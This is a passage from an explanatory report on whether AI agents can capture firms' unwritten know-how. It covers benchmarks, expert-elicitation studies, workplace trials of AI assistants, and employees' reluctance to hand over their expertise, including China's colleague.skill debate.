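Agents did worse with all the files entirely because they more often failed to open the ones they needed. They read the necessary evidence for 72.8 per cent of the criteria when they had all the files, and for 90.4 per cent when they had the selection. Once they had read it, they did about equally well in both conditions (84.2 and 82.7 per cent), so the extra files did not confuse them.

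The gain of 8.7 points is an estimate of how much it helps to tell an agent where to look. Experienced staff know where to look in their own firm, so the study measures one small piece of local know-how. The experts could only choose among existing files, not add notes or explain what a document meant. Hua and Lian also chose the experts for their ten or more years in the industry, not for their experience of this company. The study had only eight tasks, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between 1.0 and 15.6 points.

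On one task, agents scored 13.0 points lower with the experts' selection, even though they found the listed evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that an agent needed to make sense of the evidence. If so, firms that ask experienced staff to brief an agent could have the same problem, because people who know a subject well can misjudge what a newcomer needs.

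Sometimes no single document gives the answer, but a persistent reader could work it out. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an invented financial technology company. One question asks what discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract record shows zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points off for every month in which the customer had to file an urgent support request, up to 15. To reach the right answer of 15 per cent, the agent has to find that remark among 3,506 calls and then count the months with urgent requests.

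This is much like working out the haulier's pallet charges from old invoices and credit notes. The best agent answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts. On other questions about the same company, where the question or a document stated every rule, the four strongest of the six models each got 22 to 25 out of 27 right. At least two of those four got no more than 6 out of 24 right when they had to infer the missing fact. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so the drop does not measure the effect of hidden facts alone. The researchers work for Eon, which makes the benchmark.

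Even so, the result suggests that effort can replace local know-how when that know-how has left traces. Few current models do this regularly, and even the best agent failed a quarter of the time. The hardest cases required choosing between records that looked alike, such as three renewal offers, only one of which the customer had signed. On two such questions, the agents gave one right answer in a combined 84 attempts.

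In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) studied the importance of knowing whom to ask, using 18 customer-service tasks with simulated colleagues. In one version, a single colleague could look up all the information and carry out every action. In another, six colleagues each handled one part, and the agent had to discover who did what. All four models succeeded less often with six colleagues, although the drop was statistically clear for only two. The most successful model completed 65 per cent of the tasks with six colleagues, 11 percentage points fewer than with one, but that difference could be due to chance.

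An agent in the six-colleague version lacks long-serving staff's knowledge of who knows what. The test probably exaggerates how much this hurts the agent's performance, because the simulated colleagues never referred it to anyone else. If an agent rang the wrong person at the haulier's depot, she would normally refer it to the right one. Several other things also changed between the versions, including the number of colleagues, so not knowing whom to ask may not explain the whole drop.

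### What written instructions add

Skill files allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can give them to an agent or withhold them while keeping everything else the same. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 87 tasks and 18 combinations of AI model and agent software. Files written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, with gains from 4.1 to 25.7 points.

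This measures missing knowledge, but only of a general kind. Contributors drew the files from public collections or their own professional experience, and the rules barred them from including the answer to any particular task. A file might explain how specialists analyse a type of scientific signal, but none explains how a particular firm deals with a particular haulier.

The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. Office work gained 12.6 points. Li and colleagues think that files help most where training covered little of the relevant procedure. If they are right, firm-specific files could help even more, since models will not have been trained on a firm's private procedures. This is an extrapolation, and the average gain is probably too high because reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. In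 the study that Bakal cited, simple instruction files even made agents less successful.

When Li and colleagues asked the agent in three of the combinations to write its own skill files before starting work, it scored between 8.1 and 11.5 points lower than it had with no files at all. Files written by people raised scores for the same three combinations by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK*, a survey of work on agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a loss of only 1.3 points from self-written files in a previous version of the benchmark.

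Some agents never opened the files they had written. For others, writing used up effort they needed for the task, and some followed their own advice when it was confidently worded but wrong. This is not very surprising, because an agent that writes instructions before trying the work has no new information to put in them.

In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents get new information from the results of attempting tasks. One agent attempts a task using a draft skill file. A second agent reads the record of the attempt, works out what went wrong and revises the file, and the system scores the new version. The second agent can try up to four revisions, and a separate reviewer rejects any whose improvement could be just luck. On 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, the pass rate was 60.7 per cent with the resulting files and 56.4 per cent with files written by people.

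The system also revises the instructions that the second agent follows when it improves a file. Without that step the pass rate was 55.9 per cent, slightly below the result for human files. The advantage over people is therefore modest and depends on the full method. Even so, the same kind of model that wrote harmful files from what it already knew can write helpful ones when it learns from its mistakes.

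An agent can learn from its mistakes only if something reliably identifies them. Each of these tasks comes with a program that checks the result, and Tao and colleagues use the scores from such checks to decide which version of a file is better. The clerk's employer has no program that can recognise an overpayment to the haulier, so an agent that overpaid would appear to have succeeded. The firm could build a partial check from old corrected bills, but this would cover only the mistakes that people had noticed. There is no obvious way to check automatically whether a reminder offended a small supplier.

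The improved files are also as general as the ones they replaced. The result suggests that firms may soon no longer need people to write instructions for work that software can check. It does not show that an agent could learn local facts, such as the name of the woman at the depot, by repeatedly revising its file.

### Evidence from real work

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million exchanges from August 2025 in which businesses had used Anthropic's Claude models through their own software. For each type of task, they compared the average length of the business's input with the average length of Claude's output. Where the input was 1 per cent longer, the output was on average 0.38 per cent longer. At that rate, tasks with twice as much output have about six times as much input.

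Appel and colleagues treat a long output as a rough sign of complex work. They also point out that businesses pay by length, which gives firms a reason to send the model no more text than the task needs. On this reading, complex work requires disproportionately more context, and firms that cannot gather it will get less from AI. Their example is a sales strategy for a major customer, which depends partly on what account executives and marketers know but have never entered in the customer database.

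The argument is plausible, but the 0.38 figure gives it little support. It is a correlation across types of task, and differences in input length account for only 29 per cent of the variation in output length. Neither length measures quality. Reworking a large program takes a long input and often produces a long output, whether or not anybody lacks know-how. The data also leave out the tasks that matter most here, which are those that businesses never gave to Claude because they could not assemble the context. Appel and colleagues have shown that complex work comes with a lot of text, but they have not shown that unwritten knowledge is the bottleneck.

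The best-known field experiment on AI and experienced workers is now mainly of historical interest. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran it in early 2025. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, 16 experienced programmers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer on those tasks than on the ones without AI.

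AI may have failed partly because it did not know the projects as well as the programmers did, but METR's trial did not test this. The programmers had local know-how whether or not they used AI, so the trial measured AI's effect on people who already knew the work. Because it did not include newcomers to the same projects, it cannot show whether AI and experience are complements.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable, mainly because more and more programmers declined to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, but neither estimate rules out a slowdown. METR thinks the refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was, and that programmers were gaining more from AI by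 early 2026 than a year before. The slowdown of 2025 is no longer a good guide to how AI affects experienced programmers.

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 852 tasks made from records of real workplace sessions with agents. It compared 32 combinations of model and software. The best, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, scored 0.663 on a checked sample of 120 tasks.

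These tasks come from real sessions, so they are closer to a firm's daily work than tasks set in an invented company. But the score does not measure how much of the shortfall comes from missing local know-how, because an agent can also do badly by failing to deliver a file or laying it out poorly. Zhong and colleagues themselves argue against reducing performance to a single number.

### The experiment nobody has run

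No study has yet tested the same agent on the same tasks from a real firm with and without the knowledge of the firm's veterans. One obstacle is that benchmark designers, to be fair, include a task only if the agent could have found what it needed. Barres and colleagues did this in CoworkerBench, as did Gruenbaum and colleagues in Era by Eon. Hua and Lian had two reviewers confirm that the drug company's files contained enough evidence for every criterion, and they filled the one gap that turned up. This rule makes sense for comparing models, but it excludes tasks that depend on knowledge nobody wrote down.

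A modified version of Hua and Lian's study could fill this gap in the evidence. Theirs cost about $18,000, so a new one might be affordable. Researchers would keep the tasks that can't be settled from the files alone, and recruit people who had worked at the company for years. One group of agents would get only the files, a second would also get notes written by the veterans, and a third would get both and could ask the veterans questions while working. If the third group did better than the second, the difference would show how much the veterans had left out of their notes. The graders would also need to know how each case turned out, because the files might not show it.

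## Can AI learn know-how that nobody has written down?

Firms tried to put experts' know-how into computers long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s many built expert systems, programs that reason from rules of the form "if this condition holds, make this decision". Xerox, for example, had one for diagnosing copier faults. The rules had to come from experts, and collecting them took so long that people in the field called this step the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

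### Interviewing experts for their rules

To build such a system, a knowledge engineer would interview an expert or ask her to think aloud as she worked through a case. He turned her answers into rules, ran the program on other cases, and asked her to help correct its mistakes. If he had interviewed the accounts clerk, she might have told him that she distrusts an invoice when the total is a round number and the supplier has just changed its bank details. The program would have stopped an honest bill from a small firm that had moved banks. She would have added an exception, and sooner or later the exception would have let a false invoice through.

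The rules experts stated fell short of their practice partly because, as Polanyi argued, skilled people don't attend to the signs they rely on. The engineers made this worse because they often chose the program's format first and then asked experts for "rules", although some of what an expert knows may not fit that form.

Some people in the business thought researchers exaggerated how hard it is to get experts to explain what they know. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff drew on one company's experience to suggest that it could be fairly simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. In the clerk's job, the pallet rule is at the simple end and her ability to spot false invoices is at the other.

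The alternative was to skip the interview and give a computer the experts' past cases. Michalski and Chilausky (1999) describe an early comparison of the two methods for diagnosing soybean diseases, in which rules that a program generalised from examples did better than rules based on experts' own statements. But such programs needed every case as a tidy list of symptoms, and office work rarely leaves such records. Language models can instead read a chat log or a folder of e-mails as it stands and describe the patterns in ordinary sentences.

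### Working out the rules from what experts do

Cho, Funk and colleagues made a similar comparison with a language model and maths teachers in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used real tutoring conversations with young pupils, each ending in a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Expert teachers had later written the replies they would have given. In one conversation, the problem was how many cookies Mike has left if he starts with four and eats three, and the pupil answered ten. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate.

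OpenAI's GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations, with both replies, and listed the steps that expert teachers seemed to follow. One version had eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. Other researchers had already derived three steps from interviews with four expert tutors about the same task: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

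Cho and colleagues compared these and other sets of steps in two experiments. In the first, GPT-4o replied to pupils' mistakes in 122 conversations that it had not used to work out the steps. In the second, people who had never tutored maths replied to pupils' mistakes after reading one of the sets or none. The researchers recruited 500 people for the second experiment and kept 456 after exclusions. GPT-4o also graded the replies in both experiments from 0 to 10 on how useful and how caring they were, and those in the first on how human they sounded.

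| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance (points) | Novices' shortfall against experts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Steps that experts stated in interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Steps from conversations, with no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The steps in the last row did best in both experiments, beating the experts' own stated steps by 0.25 points in the first and 0.52 in the second. Both differences were statistically significant. On average, the steps brought novices to the same level as experts, but the margin of error (from −0.78 to 0.61) means there could still be a real difference in either direction.

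The steps from conversations improved on the experts' stated steps mainly in manner. Novices who had the steps from conversations came 0.82 points closer to the experts on caring, but there was no clear difference in usefulness. About 60 per cent of these novices' replies opened with something like "Good try". The interviewed experts had also mentioned encouragement, but their framework lists it only as one of many options. GPT-4o had learned a habit that the experts' own account played down, which is real know-how, but less than the paper's title suggests.

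Some of the difference may also come from the format. The experts' framework offers about ten options under each of two steps, which is a lot for a beginner to take in. Limiting GPT-4o to three steps removed its clear advantage. The comparison used one write-up of interviews with four people, so a better interview might have worked as well as the conversations.

Two other results limit what a firm can conclude. General tutoring tips from two American colleges scored about as well overall as the steps from conversations, though they led to less useful replies. Cho and colleagues also repeated the first experiment with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The steps these models wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the steps they drew from the experts' replies. Apparently their training had already covered most of what the conversations could teach them about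 correcting a child's sums. Models are not trained on a firm's private practice, so experts' records should add more about that, but this experiment could not test it.

GPT-4o's grades are also an imperfect guide to usefulness. Eight experienced tutors scored a sample of the replies, and their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but only moderately on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether the pupils learned anything. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), which describes a system for turning practitioners' experience into material for AI agents, similarly notes that researchers can score the quality of mediation advice offline but have to follow real cases to find out whether disputes get resolved.

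Short written exchanges also suit this method unusually well, because nearly everything the expert reacted to is in the text. The clerk's archive is less complete. It records that she held back an invoice in March, but not that a driver had told her that morning that the depot was on strike. It also records any false invoices she missed as genuine, so a model would learn her mistakes along with her skill.

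### Passing on good habits at work

The main evidence from a real workplace comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An outside firm supplied an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The firm had trained it further on the company's past chats, each labelled with its outcome and whether a top performer had handled it. The assistant suggested replies and links to internal documents, which staff could ignore.

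The company gave people access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare people who had the assistant with people who did not yet have it. Access raised the number of problems people solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by 30 per cent among less skilled and less experienced staff. People with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as people with more than six months' experience who did not have it. The most skilled and experienced staff worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

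This is what one would expect if the assistant was passing on the habits of top performers, who already had them. Weaker staff also began to write more like stronger ones in their chats, which supports this explanation. But the assistant also improved people's English and found documents for them, neither of which depends on tacit knowledge. The study cannot show how much of the gain came from each. Managers also decided who got access first, which could have distorted the comparison, although a small pilot with random assignment gave similar results.

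Outages of the assistant gave researchers a way to check whether staff had learned from its suggestions or were only copying them. During outages, staff who had used it for only a month took nearly as long over a chat as they had before they got it. Those who had used it for three months were still faster than before they got it, mainly if they had followed its suggestions closely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as evidence of lasting learning. The evidence is fairly good, but outages were rare and not random, and the researchers could measure only how long the chats took.

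The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening those chats by about 14 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the most common problems, which staff already knew how to handle. For the rarest problems, the assistant had few past chats to learn from, and the gain fell to 11 per cent. Firms often rely on veterans for such cases, so a model trained on records is likely to be weaker on the problems where firms most need its help.

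A more recent trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, randomly assigned access to an AI assistant among 5,940 customer-service staff who had been in the job for less than a year (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had the assistant, which suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Staff with access identified problems 7.9 per cent faster and got slightly better ratings from customers. But customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before.

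Weaker staff also gained most at Alibaba, which supports the finding that AI narrows the gap between them and their better colleagues. But among the fifth of staff with the best previous ratings, ratings fell with the assistant and more customers had to come back. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted how these staff worked, because those who used it spent longer away in other customers' chats. In the tutoring experiment and at Alibaba, AI improved the tone of an exchange more clearly than its substance, while at the software company it mostly improved speed. None of the three studies shows novices acquiring a veteran's ability to solve hard problems.

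### Asking the people who know

Somebody has to ask for a fact that left no trace in the records, such as the name of the woman at the depot. In a large firm, the first difficulty is finding out who to ask.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent to learn undocumented know-how and tested it in simulated companies. The agent had to describe an undocumented table of company data, starting with the table's name, its column names and the organisation chart. It approached a junior employee at random, asked a question and used the answer to revise its description. Then it scored the draft out of 10, listed the gaps, and decided whether to ask the same person another question or move on. If someone said that a colleague would know, the agent went to that colleague next.

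In each simulated company, one employee started out knowing everything about the table. The facts then spread to others like an infection, along both reporting lines and informal ties, and employees became less likely to pass a fact on over time. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played the employees. The researchers ran 864 simulations, varying the number of staff from 20 to 200, the levels of management from 2 to 20, and the number of informal ties.

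In 94.9 per cent of cases, the agent's final description mentioned every column in the table. This was an easy test, because the agent had the column names from the start and any mention counted, whatever it said about the column. An AI grader gave the descriptions an average of 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.7 for coherence. On an automatic measure of how closely the wording matched, they scored 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

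In simulated companies of 200 people, the agent reached the person who knew everything in only 14 per cent of runs, compared with about half in companies of 20. Yet it rated its final descriptions nearly as highly in the larger companies. It could piece the facts together from people who each knew a few of them. Informal ties made the search much shorter, from about 36 contacts per run in companies with none to about 15 in companies with the most.

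But the simulation leaves out most of what makes asking difficult. Each simulated employee had a written list of the facts they knew, so none of their knowledge was tacit in the strict sense. The settings covered the company's structure and the spread of facts, but not how busy people were or whether they had reasons to keep quiet. In a real firm, staff might well lose patience with an agent that needs 36 conversations to document one table.

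*InterviewPlayground* (2026), a test environment for AI interviewers, includes some of these difficulties. Its simulated interviewees differ in what they know and remember, how much they reveal, and how well they understand what the interviewer wants to learn. For example, some answer the literal wording of a question and miss its point. An agent that copes with such people would be more likely to work in a real firm. Zuin and colleagues have begun trying their own agent on staff at Kunumi, the company where they work. They report early signs of better documentation but give no figures.

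Once an interviewer has found the right person, the questions matter a good deal. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes interviews with senior practitioners such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. The interviewers show these experts a specific piece of work by an AI model, rather than asking only for general principles. They ask what the experts noticed, what they compared it with, and what would have changed their judgment. They then look for standards that several experts share, so that no one person's taste becomes the rule. An interviewer could use the same method with the clerk by showing her two similar invoices and asking why she would hold back only one.

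Some experts do not need such careful handling. In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026), a Siemens researcher and colleagues interviewed two specialists about turning simulation data into charts.

The two stated clear rules that the team could build directly into an AI agent. The case in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* supports D'Agapeyeff's view that elicitation is sometimes simple, at least for a subject with settled conventions.

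### Reading what people have built

Staff also leave know-how behind in the things they make. Meta (2026) describes using AI to document one of its data-processing systems, which has more than 4,100 files of code in three programming languages. AI agents had struggled to make useful changes to it. They had only five files of guidance, which covered about 5 per cent of the system's modules, or roughly 50 of the code files.

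The missing guidance included what Meta calls "tribal knowledge". For example, two modes of the system use different names for the same operation, and a programmer who swaps the names gets wrong results with no error message. Dozens of values are labeled "deprecated", which normally means they will be removed, but programmers must never delete them because older data depends on them. An agent without this information could write code that ran but was subtly wrong.

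Meta had more than 50 specialised AI agents read the whole system in one session. Eleven of them analysed it module by module, asking five questions about each module:

- What does it configure?
- How do people usually modify it?
- Which non-obvious patterns cause failures?
- What does it depend on elsewhere?
- What undocumented knowledge do the comments in the code contain?

Other agents turned the answers into guidance, criticised it over three rounds and corrected it. This produced 59 files of 25 to 35 lines each, which covered every module and recorded more than 50 non-obvious patterns. The deepest findings came from the fifth question.

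In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with the new files used about 40 per cent fewer tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a search). That reduction is useful, but Meta does not report whether the agents got more of the tasks right. Other AI agents gave the files their quality scores, which rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. So there is little evidence that the files prevent subtle errors, which was much of their purpose.

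Earlier research found that AI-written guidance made agents less successful. Meta replies that those tests used famous public projects, which the models already knew from training, so the guidance only added clutter. This is plausible and fits the evidence from SkillsBench, where the instructions agents wrote without any new information did harm. Meta's agents, by contrast, had read 4,100 files before writing their guidance. But six tasks are too few to settle whether Meta's explanation is right.

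The agents found this knowledge without interviewing any engineers, so Meta's claim that it had existed only in engineers' heads cannot be quite right. It was in the code and its comments, scattered among thousands of files, and nobody had put it together. The method can therefore recover know-how that left a mark in the code. It will not recover which engineer to call when the system fails at night, or why the team rejected a different design six years ago, unless somebody left a comment about that decision.

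### How far into tacit knowledge AI can get

Asking people and reading their work mostly yield what Collins called relational knowledge, which is tacit only because nobody has yet told the person who needs it. Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, proposes that each employee's AI assistant should remember the decisions and reasons that come up in daily work, and that assistants should ask one another questions. If Alice has a problem that Bob solved three months ago, her assistant gets his reasoning from Bob's assistant without interrupting him. Sundaresan has built a prototype but has not measured any benefit. He says that such a system captures only "residues" of tacit knowledge and inherently cannot go beyond relational knowledge to bodily skill or collective knowledge.

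He is probably right about his own system, but models that learn from behaviour can go further. They may be able to learn the clerk's skill at spotting false invoices, which is not relational knowledge because she could not explain it even if she wanted to. They could not learn bodily skills from chat logs and invoices, which don't record how people move. To capture a craftsman's manual skill, a firm would need recordings of the craftsman at work.

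Collective knowledge is the harder case. The customer-support assistant suggested suitable ways to reassure people, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". Social convention determines whether a phrase sounds helpful or glib, and nobody had given the assistant rules for it. Models can evidently reproduce a good deal of the collective knowledge people had when they produced the records. But conventions change, and people keep up by living and working among others who share them. A model that does not take part in that life needs a steady supply of new records from people who do. Collins's objection is therefore narrower than it was at first, but it is still serious for any firm that plans to capture its staff's knowledge once and then do without them.

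### Captured know-how goes out of date

Even a plain fact can cause harm if it changes after somebody writes it down. Suppose the haulier corrects its billing. An agent following the old skill file will keep deducting pallet charges, and the manufacturer will underpay. The clerk would hear about the change from her contact at the depot, but the skill file will stay wrong until somebody notices.

Records of who knows what go out of date especially easily because people change jobs. Sundaresan points out that these directories rely on staff to update them, and staff stop when they get busy. The records then become outdated, and eventually everyone abandons the directory. His proposed system would avoid the extra work by collecting knowledge while staff use AI, but it would miss what they settle in conversation elsewhere, such as over lunch.

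Meta deals with the problem by having its agents check the guidance every few weeks. They confirm that the files it mentions still exist, look for parts of the system it does not cover, and repair broken references. Meta says that "context that decays is worse than no context at all". Automatic checks work well here because the agents can always compare the guidance with the code. The clerk's employer has nothing similar to compare with guidance about its suppliers' moods, so a person would have to check it.

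Models that learn from experts' behaviour face a slower form of decay. In the customer-support study, the best staff increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that top performers will therefore contribute fewer solutions, leaving later versions of the assistant with less to learn from when new problems arise. They saw no decline during the study, but it covered only a short period. The same could happen in the accounts office. Once an agent approves most of the invoices, the archive fills up with the agent's decisions, and a model trained on it a few years later would learn very little from the clerk.

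## Will experienced staff hand over what they know?

The accounts clerk could name her contact at the depot in seconds, but she has a reason not to. While she is the only person who can get the haulier's bills corrected, losing her would cost the firm money, and both sides know this when they discuss her pay. Once that name and similar details are in a skill file, an agent or a cheaper clerk could use them instead. A bank's loan officer faces a similar choice over how much to record about her borrowers.

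### What a bonus has to make up for

Suppose the clerk earns $6,000 a year more than she could get elsewhere, because she would be hard to replace, and she expects to stay for five more years. If the firm dismissed her now, she would lose $30,000 of extra pay and perhaps another $10,000 while she looked for work. She believes her job is safe as long as nobody else can deal with the suppliers, but she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the firm will replace her if she writes a full guide. Writing it would therefore cost her an expected $12,000 (30 per cent of $40,000), so she would be better off refusing a one-off bonus of $5,000 to do it.

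Other terms could change her mind. The figures below are also invented, and are based on the risk of dismissal still being 30 per cent when a job guarantee runs out.

| Offer | Certain gain over five years | Expected loss | Is she better off writing the guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 bonus | $5,000 | $12,000 | No |
| $13,000 bonus | $13,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| $5,000 bonus and no dismissal for three years | $5,000 | $6,600 | No |
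| $5,000 bonus and no dismissal for four years | $5,000 | $4,800 | Yes |
| $5,000 bonus and $25,000 severance pay if dismissed | $5,000 | $4,500 | Yes |
| $5,000 bonus and $1,500 a year while the firm uses the guide, even if she leaves | $12,500 | $12,000 | Yes |

A promise of severance pay costs the firm nothing extra if it never dismisses her, so she could reasonably be suspicious of a firm that offered the bonus but would not put the severance in writing. If the firm kept her but stopped paying the extra $6,000, the annual payment would still help her, but severance or a job guarantee would not.

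The firm also cannot tell whether the guide is complete, because it does not know what she knows. With a one-off bonus of any size, she could take the money and leave out the depot. The annual payment gives her more reason to write a useful guide, since the firm would stop using one that did not work.

### When several people know the same thing

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) build an economic model of this problem. A firm employs workers for two periods and trains an AI system on what they reveal in the first. In the second, the firm can fall back on that system if it cannot agree on pay with the workers. Workers who expect this hold knowledge back, which immediately lowers output and makes the AI system worse. Under some conditions, even the firm is worse off than if the technology did not exist, and it would gain from a binding promise not to train AI on its workers'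 data.

Giving each worker ownership of her own data removes the reason to hold back, but it can still leave workers worse off. Suppose a second clerk knows the suppliers equally well, and the firm needs only one guide, worth $30,000 whichever clerk writes it. If one clerk refuses a low offer, the other may accept it, and the knowledge of the one who refused is then worth nothing to the firm. The guide also weakens her bargaining position. In the model's extreme case, where workers' data are perfectly interchangeable, the workers get none of the gains from AI.

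If the clerks own the knowledge jointly, the firm cannot make them compete to sell it, and they can bargain for a share of the whole $30,000. Collective ownership gives the best result in the model, though the model leaves out any quarrels over how to divide the money. Workers prefer individual ownership. In a survey by Cullen and colleagues, 70 per cent of those asked about it favoured a right to sell their own work data.

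That survey also tested whether people withhold information once they understand how firms can use their data. The 1,039 participants, all employed Americans, each watched one of two videos about AI doing office tasks. Only one video explained that firms can train such systems on data from monitoring their staff. People who saw that video were more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or leave their work undocumented. Among participants with useful information in places like private chats, those who saw it were also about 6 per cent less willing to share any of that information with their employer.

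These effects are modest, and most concern what people said they would do. One question came closer to a real choice. Cullen and colleagues asked participants, many of whom earn money by answering surveys, whether their answers could be used to help train an AI system to answer surveys. Those who had seen the video about worker data were less willing to agree.

### Won't tell or can't tell

Management researchers studied this behaviour long before AI agents existed. In *Knowledge hiding in organizations* (2012), Catherine Connelly and three co-authors defined knowledge hiding as deliberately withholding or concealing something that a colleague has asked for. They distinguished three forms. In playing dumb, the person pretends not to know. In evasive hiding, they give a misleading answer, or promise a full one later without intending to give it. In rationalised hiding, they give a reason for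 refusing, such as a confidentiality rule, which may be true.

Their questionnaire asked people to recall a time when they had turned down a colleague's request, and to rate how well various descriptions fitted what they did. People who distrusted the colleague reported more hiding. This method detects only the hiding that people notice in themselves and are willing to admit. It is also hard to apply to tacit knowledge, because an expert who will not explain herself looks much like one who cannot. When the clerk says that an invoice "just looked wrong", she may be hiding her method or may be unable to explain it.

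The definition also requires that someone has asked for the knowledge. Nobody has asked the clerk about pallets, so her silence does not count as hiding, although the firm is no better informed than if she had lied.

### Colleagues as files

In China, whether staff should hand over their know-how became a public argument in the spring of 2026. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had written a free program called colleague.skill, which City News Service says he published on 30 March. Its slogan promised "cyber-immortality". A user gives the program a departing colleague's chat messages, documents and e-mails, and it produces a skill file that an AI agent can use to imitate that person's work.

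Zhou said that it began as satire and reflected fears of layoffs and of companies that make workers automate themselves, according to Digital Today. But he told a Chinese news outlet that he had built it on a whim in under four hours to save people repetitive work, Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill*. Whatever he intended, many people took it seriously. By late May, about 18,500 users of GitHub, which hosts the code, had bookmarked it.

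In *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, the program's own documentation, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that it writes one file about how a person works, such as what she checks first when reviewing a colleague's code, and another about how she talks. A firm can use the first file without the second. Zhou, Liu and colleagues do not claim that the files reproduce anyone faithfully or improve anyone's work, and they leave both questions to later studies. They also say that nobody should have to take part.

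Some employers seem to have gone ahead anyway. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a gaming and media company in Shandong province trained an AI avatar on a former employee's chat logs, documents and decision-making habits, and had it do his job. In *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, Luo, Tang and Han describe an intern at a large technology company who had expected to write animation scripts but instead had to teach a model to write them. She said it was often quicker to write them herself. Another intern had to hand over a set of AI skills before she left.

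Other reports are weaker. Chen (2026), in *Digital avatars spark debates over human rights, ethics and job security*, mentions a social-media user who claimed that an employer had asked for an AI model of their skills and then ended their employment, but nobody has verified this. The cases show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

Within a week of colleague.skill suddenly becoming popular, Deng Xiaoxian, a product manager with a legal background, released a tool called anti-distillation.skill. Employees whose managers want their documents for AI training can run them through the tool first. It replaces the important points with what Luo and colleagues call "correct but useless nonsense" and keeps the original as a private backup. The clerk's line about the pallets might become advice to check hauliers' bills carefully for irregularities, which is true but too vague for an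 agent to catch the overcharge.

This is software-assisted evasive hiding. The tool drew more than four million views in four days, but views do not measure how many people gave their employer a doctored file. A second tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers hand over standard procedures while holding back the judgment that is hardest to replace.

China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* reports Deng's complaint that it is unfair for the people who write the most detailed reports and reflect most carefully on their work to become the easiest to replace. This should worry employers too, because when a firm dismisses the staff who document their work best, everyone else learns to write less down.

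### What professionals agreed to share

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are more reluctant to share their expertise with AI than with other people. Their experiment, run in June and July 2026, involved 61 full-time professionals in sales, marketing, human resources and management. Each spent about an hour on a simulated problem from their own field. A salesperson, for example, had to deal with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the salesperson could authorize. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then discussed it with two colleagues played by an AI model. The model turned the written answers and the discussion into a draft skill, which participants could correct.

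They then decided whether their organisation could put the material in a shared repository. The researchers told a random half of the participants that AI systems would use it and the other half that human professionals would. Thirty of the 31 people in the human group agreed (96.8 per cent), compared with 23 of the 30 in the AI group (76.7 per cent). The difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because only eight people refused. The results were similar when the researchers asked about contributing to a real repository.

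Among those who agreed, the two groups released much the same kinds of material. Both were more cautious about conversations than about finished work, often because conversations contained private remarks about other people. The groups differed more in how they saw the consequences. On a seven-point scale, the AI group rated the idea that sharing would reduce the influence their expertise gave them at 4.07 on average, compared with 3.10 in the human group. In their written answers, five people in the AI group raised the fear of replacement, compared with one in the human group. Half of the human group mentioned helping others, compared with about a quarter of the AI group.

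Song and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to share what they know. The AI group cared more than the human group about getting credit and about being able to correct or withdraw their contribution later. Some people, though, would rather stay anonymous than receive credit. Both groups wanted protection against replacement.

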